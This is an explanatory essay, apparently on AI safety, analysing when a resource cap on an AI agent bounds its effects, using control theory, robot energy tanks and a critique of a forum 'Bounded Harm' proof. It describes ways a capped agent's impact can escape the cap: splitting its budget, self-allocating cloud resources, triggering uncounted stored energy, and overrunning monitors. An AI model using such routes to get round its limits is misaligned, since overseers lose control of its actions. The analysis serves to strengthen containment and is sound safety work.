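# Environmental amplification and guarantees that rest on capping an AI agent's resources

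## What does a cap on an agent's resources promise, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, running code, sending messages, buying things or moving machinery, with little step-by-step direction from a person. A resource cap is an enforced limit on what the agent may use while it works. The operator might allow five dollars, ten kilowatt-hours or fifty messages, and a mechanism outside the agent stops it when the allowance is gone. Engineers already use such caps to control costs. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, hope caps can also limit an agent's effects. They reason that if an agent can use only a little, it can change only a little, whatever its goal.

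A resource cap is appealing because an operator can count dollars and kilowatt-hours without knowing anything about the agent's goals or writing human values down in a form that a machine can follow. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour through software, data and rules run into fundamental limits, and proposes physically restricting a machine's speed, force and reach instead.

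However, a small allowance of resources can have a small or large effect, depending on the agent's environment. For example, one match will char a wet log but can burn down a dry forest.

### What the existing proposals cap

Writers differ on what counts as a resource. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists computation, information, money, risk and human attention among the resources an agent spends in deciding what to do. Computation and money already have standard measures, but someone must choose a measure for risk or attention before capping it.

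*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) precisely defines a resource cap for agents built on large language models. A contract sets a budget bᵢ for each of several resources, and the consumption cᵢ(t) of resource i must stay at or below bᵢ at every time t. The paper's example allows 100,000 tokens (the word fragments the model reads and writes), 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and 5 dollars, and a separate clause sets a time limit. An agent that delegates work must divide its own budget among its helpers, and their shares may not total more than that budget, because otherwise an agent could escape any cap by creating more agents.

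In practice, an agent can exceed its budget before a monitor stops it. The number of tokens used by a call to a language model is known only after the call returns, so the monitor can prevent the next call but cannot cut short the current one. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. The limit such a monitor enforces is therefore the budget plus the amount used by the largest single action, and a guarantee about effects would have to be based on that larger figure.

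The benefits that Ye and Tan measured are savings. Their agents wrote and revised code for 70 programming problems, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. With the tighter limits, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0 to 52.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The case that motivates their paper also concerns money. Two agents fell into a loop of requests for clarification that lasted eleven days and cost their owners 47,000 dollars. The contract can also forbid particular tools, but every permitted call counts equally towards the budget. Reading a weather forecast uses one of the fifty allowed calls, and so does deleting a customer database.

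A survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), comes closer to limiting effects with "risk budgets", which cap an agent's tool calls, spending and external writes over a long task. An external write is a change to something outside the agent, such as a file or a database record. Capping the number of writes still doesn't limit how large each change can be.

An older and broader proposal, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), argues for picturing advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than as one agent with open-ended aims. Each service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Developers restrict the resources and information that go into each system, and a component cannot pass on information that it does not have. They also give each system an objective that is limited in space, time and scope, and that penalises resource use as well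 as effects outside the task. Under those conditions, Drexler argues, stronger optimisation makes a system safer, because abilities that the task does not need are penalised and so removed.

Penalising side effects takes more than a resource cap, because it requires a way to measure them. Drexler also claims only that optimisation "will tend to reduce risks" when the conditions hold, and he adds that listing control measures does not assert that any of them is necessary or sufficient. This is a weaker claim than saying there is a limit on how much a service with a given budget can change.

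In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building large systems out of many agents, each with capped capabilities, affordances (what its surroundings let it do, for example through a tool or an account) and resources. Some of their bounds are hard, like a fixed amount of computation or a ban on outside communication, and some are soft, like a penalty for impact. They call an agent bounded, for a given set of goals, when some constraint keeps it from attaining them all perfectly or from optimising them without cost, and they measure the bound by how far the agent falls short of an ideal agent with unlimited resources. Because this definition concerns success, an agent can fall far short of that ideal and still do great damage, possibly more than a skilled agent would.

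Hyland and colleagues also concede that interacting agents can behave chaotically, or in ways that no single agent's properties would predict, so limits on each agent do not automatically limit the system as a whole. They answer that people can log and read the messages between agents more easily than the inner workings of one large model. This is a good reason to expect better oversight, but it does not quantify the effects.

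These caps leave out the environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, account for it when they rate an agent's efficacy, its power to affect things. Their scale runs from 0 to 5 and depends on how much control the agent has within its environment and how consequential that environment is. An agent with a constrained set of actions in the physical world scores 3, the same as an agent with comprehensive control over a simulation. They write that the setting "can amplify even limited capabilities". They offer the scale as a heuristic for use before deployment, and its levels have no units, so nobody can combine them with a budget to calculate a bound.

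### Terms, with a greenhouse as the example

Suppose an agent controls an electric heater in a greenhouse. With the heater off, the air would be 15 °C at noon. Each kilowatt-hour (kWh) the agent uses during the morning raises the noon temperature by half a degree, and the operator allows 10 kWh.

| Term | Meaning | In the greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | A measured quantity that the agent uses or spends | Electricity; say 8 kWh by noon |
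| Resource cap, B | An enforced upper limit on the total | B = 10 kWh |
| Baseline | The reference course of events, usually the one in which the agent does nothing | Heater off: 15 °C at noon |
| Impact | The distance between what happens with the agent's actions and the baseline | 8 kWh gives 19 °C, an impact of 4 degrees |
| World model | The mathematical description of the environment relative to which someone proves a guarantee | Noon temperature = 15 + 0.5 × kWh used |
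| Worst-case response, ω(B) | The largest impact that any permitted use of B can produce by a given time | ω(10) = 5 degrees at noon |
| Gain | Impact per unit of input | 4 degrees ÷ 8 kWh = 0.5 degrees per kWh |
| Lipschitz constant, K | A number such that changing the input by d never changes the output by more than K times d | K = 0.5: using 6 kWh instead of 8 changes the noon temperature by at most 1 degree |

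An upper limit on the gain, called a gain bound, turns the cap into a guarantee. If the heater adds at most 0.5 degrees per kWh and the agent can use at most 10 kWh, the temperature can rise by at most 5 degrees. A Lipschitz constant is a slightly stronger condition, because it compares any two inputs with each other, whereas the gain compares an input with the baseline. Suppose a different heater does nothing until the agent has used 4 kWh and then adds 2 degrees all at once. Its gain never exceeds 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 degrees per kWh, but it has no Lipschitz constant, since 3.99 and 4.00 kWh lead to temperatures 2 degrees apart. Gain bounds and Lipschitz constants are both amplification bounds, meaning stated limits on ω(B).

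All of these figures depend on the chosen impact measure and baseline. Measuring impact in degrees at noon leaves out the temperature at midnight and any effect on the tomatoes. Changing the baseline also changes the impact. If a gardener would otherwise have heated the greenhouse to 18 °C by hand, the same 19 °C is an impact of 1 degree.

Finally, the world model may be wrong. Suppose the agent's control panel also has a switch for a large gas boiler, and a signal using a thousandth of a kWh turns the boiler on and heats the air by 30 degrees. The agent stays far below its cap, but the temperature rise exceeds the bound of 5 degrees. The gain through the switch is 30,000 degrees per kWh because the boiler's fuel doesn't count toward the agent's cap. Any guarantee that relies on a world model can fail in this way, including those sought under the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, a research programme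 for proving AI systems safe.

### The "Bounded Harm" theorem

A post on an online forum, which was not peer reviewed, tries to prove that the cap limits harm. It uses linear logic, a formal system in which a proof cannot use the same assumption twice. The post models an agent's reasoning and actions in this system, so that every action consumes part of a finite stock of resources R. Its "Bounded Harm" theorem states that the total harm the agent can do is at most |R|, the size of the stock. In outline, the argument is that every harmful action consumes resources, and resources can change form but cannot be created, so the harm must stop when the stock runs out.

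Linear logic is well suited to accounting for an agent's resources, but a cap on those resources holds only if the accounting includes any the agent acquires along the way. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials, and can use that access to allocate resources to itself.

A longer proof in the post's appendix starts from harmful actions with costs r₁, …, rₙ, which together come to at most |R|. It assumes that an action of cost r does harm of at most f(r), where f is some increasing function. It then strings three inequalities together:

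total harm ≤ f(r₁) + … + f(rₙ) ≤ f(r₁ + … + rₙ) ≤ f(|R|)

The proof ends with a bound of f(|R|), but the theorem states a bound of |R|. To get from the first to the second, f(|R|) would have to be no larger than |R|. That assumes a fixed limit on harm per unit of resources, which the proof does not justify.

The more serious gap is f itself. The rules of linear logic govern what the agent uses up, but not how the world responds, which is what f describes. The environment's amplification therefore enters the proof as an unexamined premise. If harm has any ceiling, some f always exists, because we can define f(r) as the worst harm that a single action using r or less can do. This function never decreases as r grows, which is all the proof requires. But if a command that uses few resources can open the gates of a dam, f(r) includes the flood even when r is small. If the flood is also the worst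 harm possible, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but no smaller than the largest possible impact.

The first inequality also depends on an unstated assumption about the environment, that combined harm is at most the sum of the separate harms. If a vault opens only when two keys are turned together, turning both can do more harm than the sum of the harms from turning each alone.

The middle inequality can fail even if f is well supported. It requires that many small actions never do more harm than one large action using the same total resources, which does not follow from f being increasing. Suppose f is the square root and the budget is 100. A single action that uses the whole budget can do at most √100 = 10 units of harm. A hundred actions that use 1 unit of the budget each can do 1 unit of harm each, for a total of 100. Ten thousand actions that use 0.01 each can do 0.1 each,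 for a total of 1,000. If there is no minimum amount an action must use, the agent can keep dividing its budget and the total grows without limit. The square root is a plausible choice for f, since market prices move in response to large orders along roughly that curve.

The step is valid with a gain bound, meaning a constant K such that f(r) is at most K × r for every r. The total harm is then at most K × (r₁ + … + rₙ), and so at most K × |R|, however the agent divides its budget. No such K exists for the square root, because its gain, √r ÷ r = 1/√r, rises without limit as the actions get smaller.

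Another repair is to judge the agent's actions together rather than one at a time. The worst-case response ω(B) covers every permitted way of using the whole budget, including the split-up budgets and the paired keys. Replacing f with ω(B) closes the second gap, and the resulting bound needs no proof because impact is at most ω(B) by definition. The entire difficulty is then to justify a particular figure or formula for ω(B) and to identify the environments in which it is small enough to be useful.

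## What must be true of the environment for the cap to bound impact?

To define ω(B) exactly, take every input that costs the agent at most B in total, where an input is everything the agent does from start to finish. Let each one run until a chosen time t, and measure how far the world then is from the baseline. The worst-case response is the supremum of these distances, the smallest number that none of them exceeds:

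ω(B) = sup { impact of u at time t : cost of u ≤ B }

A cap of B therefore guarantees an impact of at most D exactly when ω(B) ≤ D, because some input within the cap has an impact greater than D if and only if ω(B) > D.

The supremum covers every input the cap allows, so it covers whatever a very capable agent would choose. Even an agent that watches the world and adapts its plans produces one of those inputs. A guarantee based on ω(B) therefore needs no assumption about the agent's goals or intelligence, provided that the cap holds and the world model is right.

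There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so a figure for ω(B) has to come from a condition on the environment that someone can state and check.

### Four conditions, from weak to strong

The weakest candidate is a bounded state space, where the world can vary only within a fixed range. If the air in the greenhouse always stays between −20 and 60 °C, no agent can change its temperature by more than 80 degrees. But this bound is the same whether the budget is 10 kWh or a million kWh, so the cap contributes nothing to it.

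Continuity at zero requires ω(B) to shrink to zero as B does. For any tolerance D above zero, some positive budget is then safe, but continuity doesn't determine how small that budget must be. Suppose ω(B) = 1/(1 + ln(1/B)) for budgets up to 1. A budget of 1 allows an impact of 1, and to reduce the impact to 0.01 the operator would have to cut the budget to about 10⁻⁴³. Continuity at zero also holds trivially when the agent acts in whole units. An agent whose budget is counted in messages can do nothing with less than one message, so ω(B) is zero for all smaller budgets, even if a single message can open a dam.

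A Hölder condition supplies the missing rate by requiring ω(B) ≤ C × B^α for some constant C and some exponent α between 0 and 1. With α = ½, the operator must cut the budget a hundredfold to cut the bound on impact tenfold. This square root applies to the whole budget, unlike the one in the "Bounded Harm" proof, so dividing the budget does not change the bound.

The Lipschitz condition is the case α = 1, extended to any pair of inputs. The bound on impact is then proportional to the budget.

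| Condition on the environment | What it implies for ω(B) | Budget that keeps impact at or below D |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded state space of width M | ω(B) ≤ M for every B | None known, if D is below M |
| Continuity | ω(B) → 0 as B → 0 | Some positive budget, of unknown size |
| Hölder, with constant C and exponent α | ω(B) ≤ C × B^α | (D/C)^(1/α) |
| Lipschitz, with constant K | ω(B) ≤ K × B | D/K |

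These conditions all concern the overall response to an input, not the laws that govern the world from moment to moment. Those laws would be easier to examine, but even perfectly smooth laws can produce an unlimited response.

### A system that is stable until something pushes it

The standard illustration comes from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with steering systems that change over time. Sontag, in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, describes a world whose state is a single number x, which changes at the rate

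dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)u

where u is now the strength of the input at each moment. With no input, dx/dt = −x, and any displacement from zero dies away exponentially. If x starts at 0 it stays there, so the baseline is 0 and the impact is simply the size of x. The factor x² + 1 multiplies the input, so a unit of input does more the further x already is from zero.

Let the cost of an input be the total of |u| over time. The easiest way to find ω(B) is to follow arctan(x), the angle whose tangent is x. Its rate of change is dx/dt divided by x² + 1, which comes to

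−x/(x² + 1) + u

While x is positive, the first term is negative, so the angle grows no faster than the input. (The same argument applies with the signs reversed when x is negative.) The angle therefore never exceeds the total input B, and if B is below π/2 (about 1.571), x never exceeds tan(B). An agent can get arbitrarily close to this limit by using its whole budget in a very short burst, because the pull back towards zero then has almost no time to act. So ω(B) is exactly tan(B).

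| Budget B | Worst-case response ω(B) | Gain, ω(B) ÷ B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.546 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 1.5 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| 1.57 | 1,256 | 800 |
| π/2 or more | No limit | No limit |

For budgets up to 0.5, the gain in this world appears to be about 1. Extrapolating from that figure would predict an impact of about 1.7 at a budget of 1.6, but at that budget the agent can send x to infinity. Raising the budget from 1.5 to 1.57, an increase of less than 5 per cent, multiplies the worst case by 89. A small gain at budgets near zero therefore can't be used to predict the impact of a slightly larger budget.

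Imprecise enforcement is dangerous in such a world. A cap of 1.2 would limit impact to 2.6 if enforced exactly, but a 40 per cent overrun, like the one in Ye and Tan's trial, would bring total resource use to 1.68, where impact has no upper bound.

Observing the system when u is zero also doesn't reveal how strongly it can respond to other inputs. The system dx/dt = −x + u behaves identically then, yet its worst-case response is just B for every budget B. Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, asks whether small inputs always have small effects on a system that is stable without input. They do for linear systems, in which effects add up, but not necessarily for nonlinear ones.

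### Limiting the peak and limiting the total

Sontag introduced a condition in the late 1980s that rules out such explosions. A system has input-to-state stability, or ISS, if every course of events satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + γ(peak of |u|)

Here x₀ is the starting state. The function β represents the effect of the starting state, which fades to zero with time, and γ is an increasing function that is zero when the input is zero. In the long run, the input's largest value limits how far the state can stray.

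This fits a rate limit, such as a maximum number of messages per minute, better than a budget. An agent with a budget of 10 kWh can use 1 kilowatt for ten hours or 100 kilowatts for six minutes. The budget alone doesn't limit the peak, which is a hundred times higher in the second case.

Integral input-to-state stability, or integral ISS, replaces the peak with an accumulated total. Angeli, Sontag and Wang, in *Further Equivalences and Semiglobal Versions of Integral Input to State Stability*, define it by the inequality

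α(|x(t)|) ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + ∫ σ(|u(s)|) ds

in which α and σ are increasing functions that start from zero. We can read σ as a price list, which gives the charge per unit of time for an input of each strength. The integral is then the agent's total bill, and a resource cap is a limit on that bill.

In *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, Sontag gives a world in which a budget works but a rate limit can fail:

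dx/dt = −arctan(x) + u

The pull towards zero is never stronger than π/2, so a steady input of 2 overcomes it and pushes x upwards forever. But x can never be further from zero than its starting distance plus the total input, so a budget of B lets it move at most B further out. Mironchenko (2023), in *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems*, gives a more extreme example, dx/dt = −x/(1 + x²) + u, where the pull weakens as x grows. If x starts far enough from zero, even a tiny steady input drives it away without limit, and from x = 100 an input of 0.01 is enough. This system also has integral ISS.

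A rate limit can also bound impact where a cap on the total does not. In the tangent example, if x starts at zero, a rate limit of 0.5 keeps it at or below 1 forever, however large the total, because at x = 1 the pull back cancels the strongest permitted push. A budget of 1.6 with no rate limit puts no bound on x. But the rate limit works only from some starting values. Sontag shows that if x starts at √2, an input that begins at about 0.71 and fades to zero as 1/√(2t + 2) still drives x to infinity.

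Angeli and colleagues prove that integral ISS is equivalent to a pair of simpler properties. One is that displacements die away when there is no input. The other they call "bounded energy bounded state", and it requires that a finite total input, priced by some σ, keeps the state finite:

α(|x(t)|) ≤ γ(|x₀|) + ∫ σ(|u(s)|) ds + c

A budget guarantee relies mainly on this inequality, but the constant c permits some impact even when the budget is almost zero. Angeli and colleagues show that if displacements die away when there is no input, the functions can always be chosen to eliminate c. They also note that a system with integral ISS can't reach infinity in finite time. The tangent example therefore lacks integral ISS, because a steady input of 1 sends x from zero to infinity in about 2.4 units of time.

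#### The operator must charge the right price

Integral ISS guarantees that the effect of an input can be bounded by adding up some function σ of its intensity over time, but the operator's cap may use a different function. A utility company charges for energy in proportion to the amount used, and an agent's call limit counts each call equally however fast the calls come. If σ rises faster than proportionally with intensity, both measures give bursts too little weight.

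A repair that Sontag makes to a relative of the tangent example shows how serious this can be. Adding a stronger restoring force to the system's controls gives

dx/dt = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)u

The cubic term now outgrows the amplified input, and the system has ISS, so no bounded input can make x grow without bound. Because the system's laws don't change over time, it also has integral ISS. Yet an agent with a budget of 2, counted as the plain total of |u|, can still push x arbitrarily far by spending the budget fast enough. At a rate of 100, x reaches nearly 100, and at a rate of 1,000, it reaches nearly 1,000. To get a guarantee, the operator must either cap the peak of |u| as well as its total or count intense inputs more heavily against the budget.

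#### How to verify the condition

Checking these inequalities directly would again mean trying every input. Control theorists instead look for a function V of the state that plays the part of stored energy. It is zero at rest, positive elsewhere, and grows without limit as the state moves away. For integral ISS, it must satisfy

dV/dt ≤ −ρ(|x|) + σ(|u|)

at every state x and for every input strength u, where ρ is positive except at zero. In words, input may add to V at a limited rate, and otherwise V falls. Adding up this inequality over time shows that V never exceeds its starting value plus the agent's bill. For the arctan world, V = x × arctan(x) works.

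This means checking a condition at single moments instead of over infinitely many histories. Someone still has to find V. For physical systems the actual energy is often a good candidate, which is why passive systems are useful here. Angeli, Sontag and Wang proved that a suitable V exists whenever a system has integral ISS, so for those systems the method can fail only because nobody finds V.

Even when V exists, the theorems mostly concern systems whose laws stay the same over time. If those laws are smooth enough, ISS implies integral ISS, but Heni (2024) points out that this implication can fail when the laws change. A guarantee based on a rate limit would then not carry over to a budget.

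The other gap is that the definitions require a gain to exist but, as Sontag explains, leave its value open. For example, dx/dt = −x + ux has integral ISS. Starting from x = 1, a burst of input totaling B multiplies x by e^B, so the impact can approach 1.7 with a budget of 1, 147 with a budget of 5, and 22,025 with a budget of 10. The condition holds in all three cases, but an operator who expected ten units of input to have roughly ten times the effect of one would greatly underestimate the impact. Grüne (2002) developed a variant of ISS that gives quantitative stability margins, which is closer to what a budget guarantee requires.

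### Comparing the outcome with the baseline

ISS and integral ISS both measure how far the state is from a fixed resting point, but impact is the distance from the baseline, which may be moving. For example, the greenhouse warms and cools during the day even with the heater off, and markets and companies never come to rest.

Mironchenko's system shows that the difference matters. Let x start at 100. In the baseline case, with no input, x takes about 5,004 units of time to fall to 1. Suppose the agent instead pushes x from 100 to 101 at the start, using 1 unit of its budget. x stays bounded, as integral ISS guarantees, and never exceeds 101. But the pull towards zero is weaker at larger values of x, so the pushed trajectory falls behind the baseline. When the baseline reaches 1, the pushed trajectory is still at about 14. A budget of 1 has produced an impact of about 13, even though the state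 stayed within its expected range the whole time.

Incremental stability compares two courses of events directly. Let x(t) be the course that follows from input u, and z(t) the one that follows from input v. Incremental ISS requires that

|x(t) − z(t)| ≤ max{ β(|x₀ − z₀|, t), γ(peak of |u − v|) }

If both courses start from the same state, the first term is zero. If v is the baseline input, the left-hand side equals the impact. The baseline can include the gardener's own heating or the work of other agents, and u − v is then what the agent adds.

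Incremental ISS is usually more demanding than ordinary ISS. According to *Backstepping controller synthesis and characterizations of incremental stability* (2012), it implies ordinary ISS if the system has a resting point when there is no input and distance from that point is continuous and grows without limit.

But incremental ISS still measures the peak of the input. A budget guarantee needs the accumulated total from integral ISS and the comparison of two courses from incremental ISS:

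α(|x(t) − z(t)|) ≤ β(|x₀ − z₀|, t) + ∫ σ(|u(s) − v(s)|) ds

If both courses start from the same state and the operator's meter counts at least σ, the integral is at most B, so α(impact) ≤ B and ω(B) ≤ α⁻¹(B). With integral ISS alone, a small budget could still shift the world onto a different course, as in Mironchenko's system, and with incremental ISS alone, the agent could save up its budget for one enormous burst.

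*On an integral variant of incremental input/output-to-state stability* (2023) uses a condition closely related to this combined condition. The paper studies detectability, which is whether an observer can work out a system's hidden state from its inputs and outputs, so its inequality also includes the measured outputs.

For one common class of systems, an explicit bound is available. *State Estimation of Continuous-time Dynamical Systems with Uncertain Inputs with Bounded Variation* (2020) treats worlds of the form dx/dt = f(x) + u, in which the input simply adds to the rate of change and f has Lipschitz constant L. The gap between two courses can grow for two reasons. Any difference between the inputs adds to the gap directly, and the existing gap can widen at a rate of at most L times its size. A standard result called Grönwall's inequality combines these effects into

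|x(t) − z(t)| ≤ ( |x₀ − z₀| + ∫ |u(s) − v(s)| ds ) × e^(Lt)

With the same starting state and a budget of B, this gives ω(B) ≤ B × e^(Lt). At any fixed time t, the bound is proportional to the budget, with a Lipschitz constant e^(Lt) that grows with t. Resource use is also measured as the total of |u|, so the agent gains nothing from bursts. The tangent example falls outside this class because its input is multiplied by x² + 1 rather than added. That multiplication allows a smooth law to produce an infinite response.

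### When the environment feeds back on itself

Large environments have many interacting parts. If the parts form a chain, where each affects only the next, their gains multiply. Ten stages that each double their input have a combined gain of 1,024, which is large but finite. Sontag notes that a chain of systems with input-to-state stability (ISS) always has ISS, and that the same is true of incremental ISS.

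A loop is less predictable, because a change can return to its starting point and go round again. Sontag's lecture includes an example, due to Angeli, from secure communication. A transmitter sends a signal to a receiver that runs the same equations, with that signal as its input. The receiver has incremental ISS, so even if it starts from a different state, it synchronises with the transmitter to within an error that depends on the noise. The transmitter feeds its own output back in as input, and its behaviour is chaotic. Testing a component by itself can therefore be very misleading about how it will behave once its output can return to it.

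The small-gain theorem gives a condition under which a loop stays under control. George Zames proved the original version in 1966. A microphone near its own loudspeaker shows how it works. Suppose a fraction k of any sound from the loudspeaker finds its way back through the microphone and comes out again. A sound of size 1 then returns as k, then as k², then as k³, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

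1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

and if k is 1 or more, the total has no limit, at least until the equipment reaches its maximum volume or breaks. The general argument is similar. If y is the total response, u is the input, and the loop returns at most k times y, then y ≤ u + ky. Provided that y is finite, we can rearrange this to get y ≤ u/(1 − k).

The loop gain k is the product of the gains around the loop, so one part may amplify as long as another part dampens enough. A part with gain 1.6 and a part with gain 0.5 give k = 0.8, and the loop multiplies the original input by at most 5. Small errors in measuring k matter more as k approaches 1. If we know only that k lies between 0.85 and 0.95, the multiplier could be anything from 6.7 to 20.

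*A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems* (Ingalls and Sontag, 2018) extends the theorem to gains that vary with the size of the signal. It replaces the number k with an increasing function γ and requires γ(r) < r for every r above some threshold r₀. In outline, suppose the peak response Y is no larger than the largest of three things: the effect of the starting state, the effect of the input, and the returning signal γ(Y). If Y is above r₀, the returning signal can't be the largest, because then Y would be at most γ(Y), which is smaller than Y. Y is therefore no larger than the greater of the effects of the starting state and the input.

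The threshold is useful in practice because small disturbances may circulate in a loop forever without growing large. The theorem still gives a bound in that case, but the bound has a floor of up to 3r₀, which reducing the budget cannot remove. If the effects add up, instead of only the largest one counting, the condition must also leave some margin between γ(r) and r.

Ingalls and Sontag's version of the theorem suits resource budgets because it lets the user choose how to measure the input, including by its total over time, and because it also applies to incremental stability. An engineer could treat the agent's total resource use as the input and the gap between the actual course and the baseline as the output, then check the loop gain for that pair.

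A loop gain below 1 is sufficient but not necessary. A thermostat responds strongly to a rise in temperature, but its response lowers the temperature. The small-gain theorem depends only on the strength of the returning signal, not its direction, so many safe loops fail its condition. If the loop gain is above 1, this proof is unavailable, and someone would have to find another argument or treat ω(B) as unknown.

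### The bound depends on what the operator measures

The gain depends on how we measure the impact and the input. In the tangent example, suppose we report impact as arctan(x) instead of x. This value never grows faster than the input, so the gain is at most 1, and for budgets below π/2 the impact is at most B. But the environment has not changed, and with a budget of 1.57 the agent can still push x past 1,000. On the new scale, 1,000 and infinity are only about 0.001 apart.

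Sontag reports a general theorem of this kind. Take any system with ISS whose state consists of n numbers, where n is not 4 or 5 (mathematicians had not settled those cases when he wrote). After a suitable change of coordinates, the system satisfies

∫ |x(s)|² ds ≤ |x₀|² + ∫ |u(s)|² ds

so that, counting both state and input by their accumulated squares, its gain is at most 1. In his lecture Sontag calls the result "totally useless in practice", because nobody can construct the coordinates explicitly. It does show that a claim such as "this environment has a gain of 1" means little unless it comes with the two measures. An operator has to choose an impact measure that tracks the harm people care about, and then accept whatever gain results.

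The choice of input measure is just as important. Suppose a gate opens when it receives the right 64-bit key and ignores every other message. Sending any of the 2⁶⁴ possible keys takes the same resources. If the cap limits message length, then ω is zero below 64 bits and equals the full effect of opening the gate from 64 bits upwards, with no useful bound in between. A cap tight enough to exclude the key would also exclude every other message of that length, including harmless ones the agent needs for its work. A Lipschitz condition doesn't help either, since the right key and a wrong one may differ in a single bit.

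With 50 random attempts, an agent has about a 3 in a billion billion chance of guessing the key. That is a good reason for confidence, but it supports a claim about probability, not about the worst case, and it depends on what the agent knows. If someone has left the key in a file the agent can read, the agent needs only one message, which is no longer than a message containing a wrong guess.

The operator could instead count each message against the cap according to its effect, so that sending the right key uses as much of the cap as opening the gate. The gain would then be 1 by construction. But the operator would have to know in advance which messages open which gates, and counting bits or dollars was attractive because it seemed not to require that knowledge.

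## Which engineered systems already have such a bound?

Engineers limit amplification in some robots by metering the energy that the motors supply. They can also measure whether a line of cars amplifies a slowdown, and prove that certain computer programs respond in proportion to changes in their data. We can ask what each bound covers, what it assumes and how to check it.

### Robots with an energy budget

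A robot that works near people will touch things that its designers never modelled. Many roboticists therefore limit the energy its motors can supply instead of trying to predict everything it might meet. The usual tool is an energy tank, which despite its name is a number in the control software. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, describe how it works:

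1. Before the task starts, a supervising program puts an energy budget into the tank, say 5 joules. (Lifting an apple by a metre takes about 1 joule.)
2. At each moment, the controller chooses a force for the motors to apply. It can use any method to choose.
3. The software calculates how much energy the force has given the robot and subtracts it from the tank. When the motors slow the robot down, they take energy out of it, and the software adds that energy back to the tank.
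4. Once the tank is down to a small reserve, the software blocks any force that would drain it further. The robot may then have to wait for the supervising program to refill the tank.

The calculation in the third step can be exact. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, show that if a motor holds its torque (its turning force) constant between two readings, the energy it supplies is the torque times the change in the joint's angle. A torque of 2 newton-metres that turns a joint by 0.1 radians supplies 0.2 joules. The calculation needs an angle sensor on the motor, but no model of the robot or of whatever it is touching.

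Where energy is metered also matters. Groothuis, Folkertsma and Stramigioli (2018), in *A General Approach to Achieving Stability and Safe Behavior*, give each motor its own energy budget and enforce it at the point where control messages are converted into physical energy. If a central computer did the metering, a lost or delayed message could leave a motor applying its last force and supplying uncounted energy.

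Any kinetic energy the motors add to the robot comes out of the tank, so while nothing touches the robot, its kinetic energy plus the energy in the tank cannot exceed their starting total. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, prove that in free motion the kinetic energy never exceeds its starting value plus the energy in the tank, minus the reserve. If a robot with 10 kg of moving parts starts at rest with 5 joules in the tank, those parts can never all move faster than 1 metre per second at once. The gain from the budget to the robot's kinetic energy is therefore at most 1, whatever controller is used.

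### Energy that the environment has already stored

The tank makes the robot a passive system, one that never gives out more energy than it has received plus what it had stored at the start. In symbols, passivity requires that

V(x(t)) − V(x(0)) ≤ ∫ y(s) u(s) ds

Here V is the stored energy, the same kind of function used to prove integral input-to-state stability. The input u might be a force on the robot's hand and the output y the hand's velocity, so their product is the power flowing in. The left-hand side is the increase in stored energy, and the right-hand side is the energy the outside world has supplied.

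Roboticists value this property because two passive systems joined together form another passive system. A passive robot can therefore touch any passive object, however complicated, without the pair generating energy. Califano and colleagues cite a proof that for any robot that is not passive, there is a passive environment that would make the combination unstable. Many researchers conclude that a robot must be passive if its surroundings are unknown.

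But a passive environment may already contain a great deal of energy. Jan Willems's *Dissipative dynamical systems part I* (1972), which founded the general theory, defines a system's available storage S(x) as the most energy that anyone could draw from it, starting from state x, after subtracting the energy they put in. Formally, S(x) is the supremum of this difference over everything that someone could do to the system from that state. A system is passive if S(x) is finite for every state.

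Suppose an agent puts at most B joules into a passive environment that starts in state x₀. The energy that comes out elsewhere, less the energy the agent put in, can't exceed the available storage. Therefore

energy released ≤ B + S(x₀)

This bound holds for any agent and any passive environment, but the size of S(x₀) makes it hard to use as the guarantee that a resource cap was supposed to provide.

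A 1,000 kg rock balanced at the edge of a 10-metre drop has an available storage of about 98,000 joules, its weight times the height (1,000 × 9.8 × 10). A push of 1 joule tips it over the edge and releases all of that energy. The rock and the cliff are passive, since they create no energy. The bound on the energy released is the storage plus the push, or 98,001 joules, and it is correct. But cutting the energy budget for the push to a tenth of a joule lowers the bound only to 98,000.1 joules, so the bound is vacuous.

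If the rock instead lay on flat ground a metre from the edge, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, dragging it to the edge would take about 4,900 joules of work, so a cap of 1 joule would prevent the fall. The available storage is 98,000 joules in both positions, so the passivity inequality doesn't distinguish between them. To benefit from the friction, the operator has to know where the rock and every other store of energy are, and how much work it takes to release each one.

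In an 1873 essay on determinism, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described systems whose potential energy cannot turn into motion until they reach a certain configuration. He observed that the work needed to bring a system to that point may be vanishingly small and bears no definite proportion to the energy released. His examples included a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest, and a little word that starts a war. He thought that the higher something ranks in the scale of existence, the more of these critical points it has.

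An energy budget therefore works best in a workspace cleared of stored energy. A factory can keep raised loads, compressed springs and fuel away from a robot, and the stored energy that remains may be small enough to tally. Outside such a space, the total is usually far too large to give a useful bound, since a litre of petrol alone holds more than 30 million joules.

### Passive robots can still be dangerous

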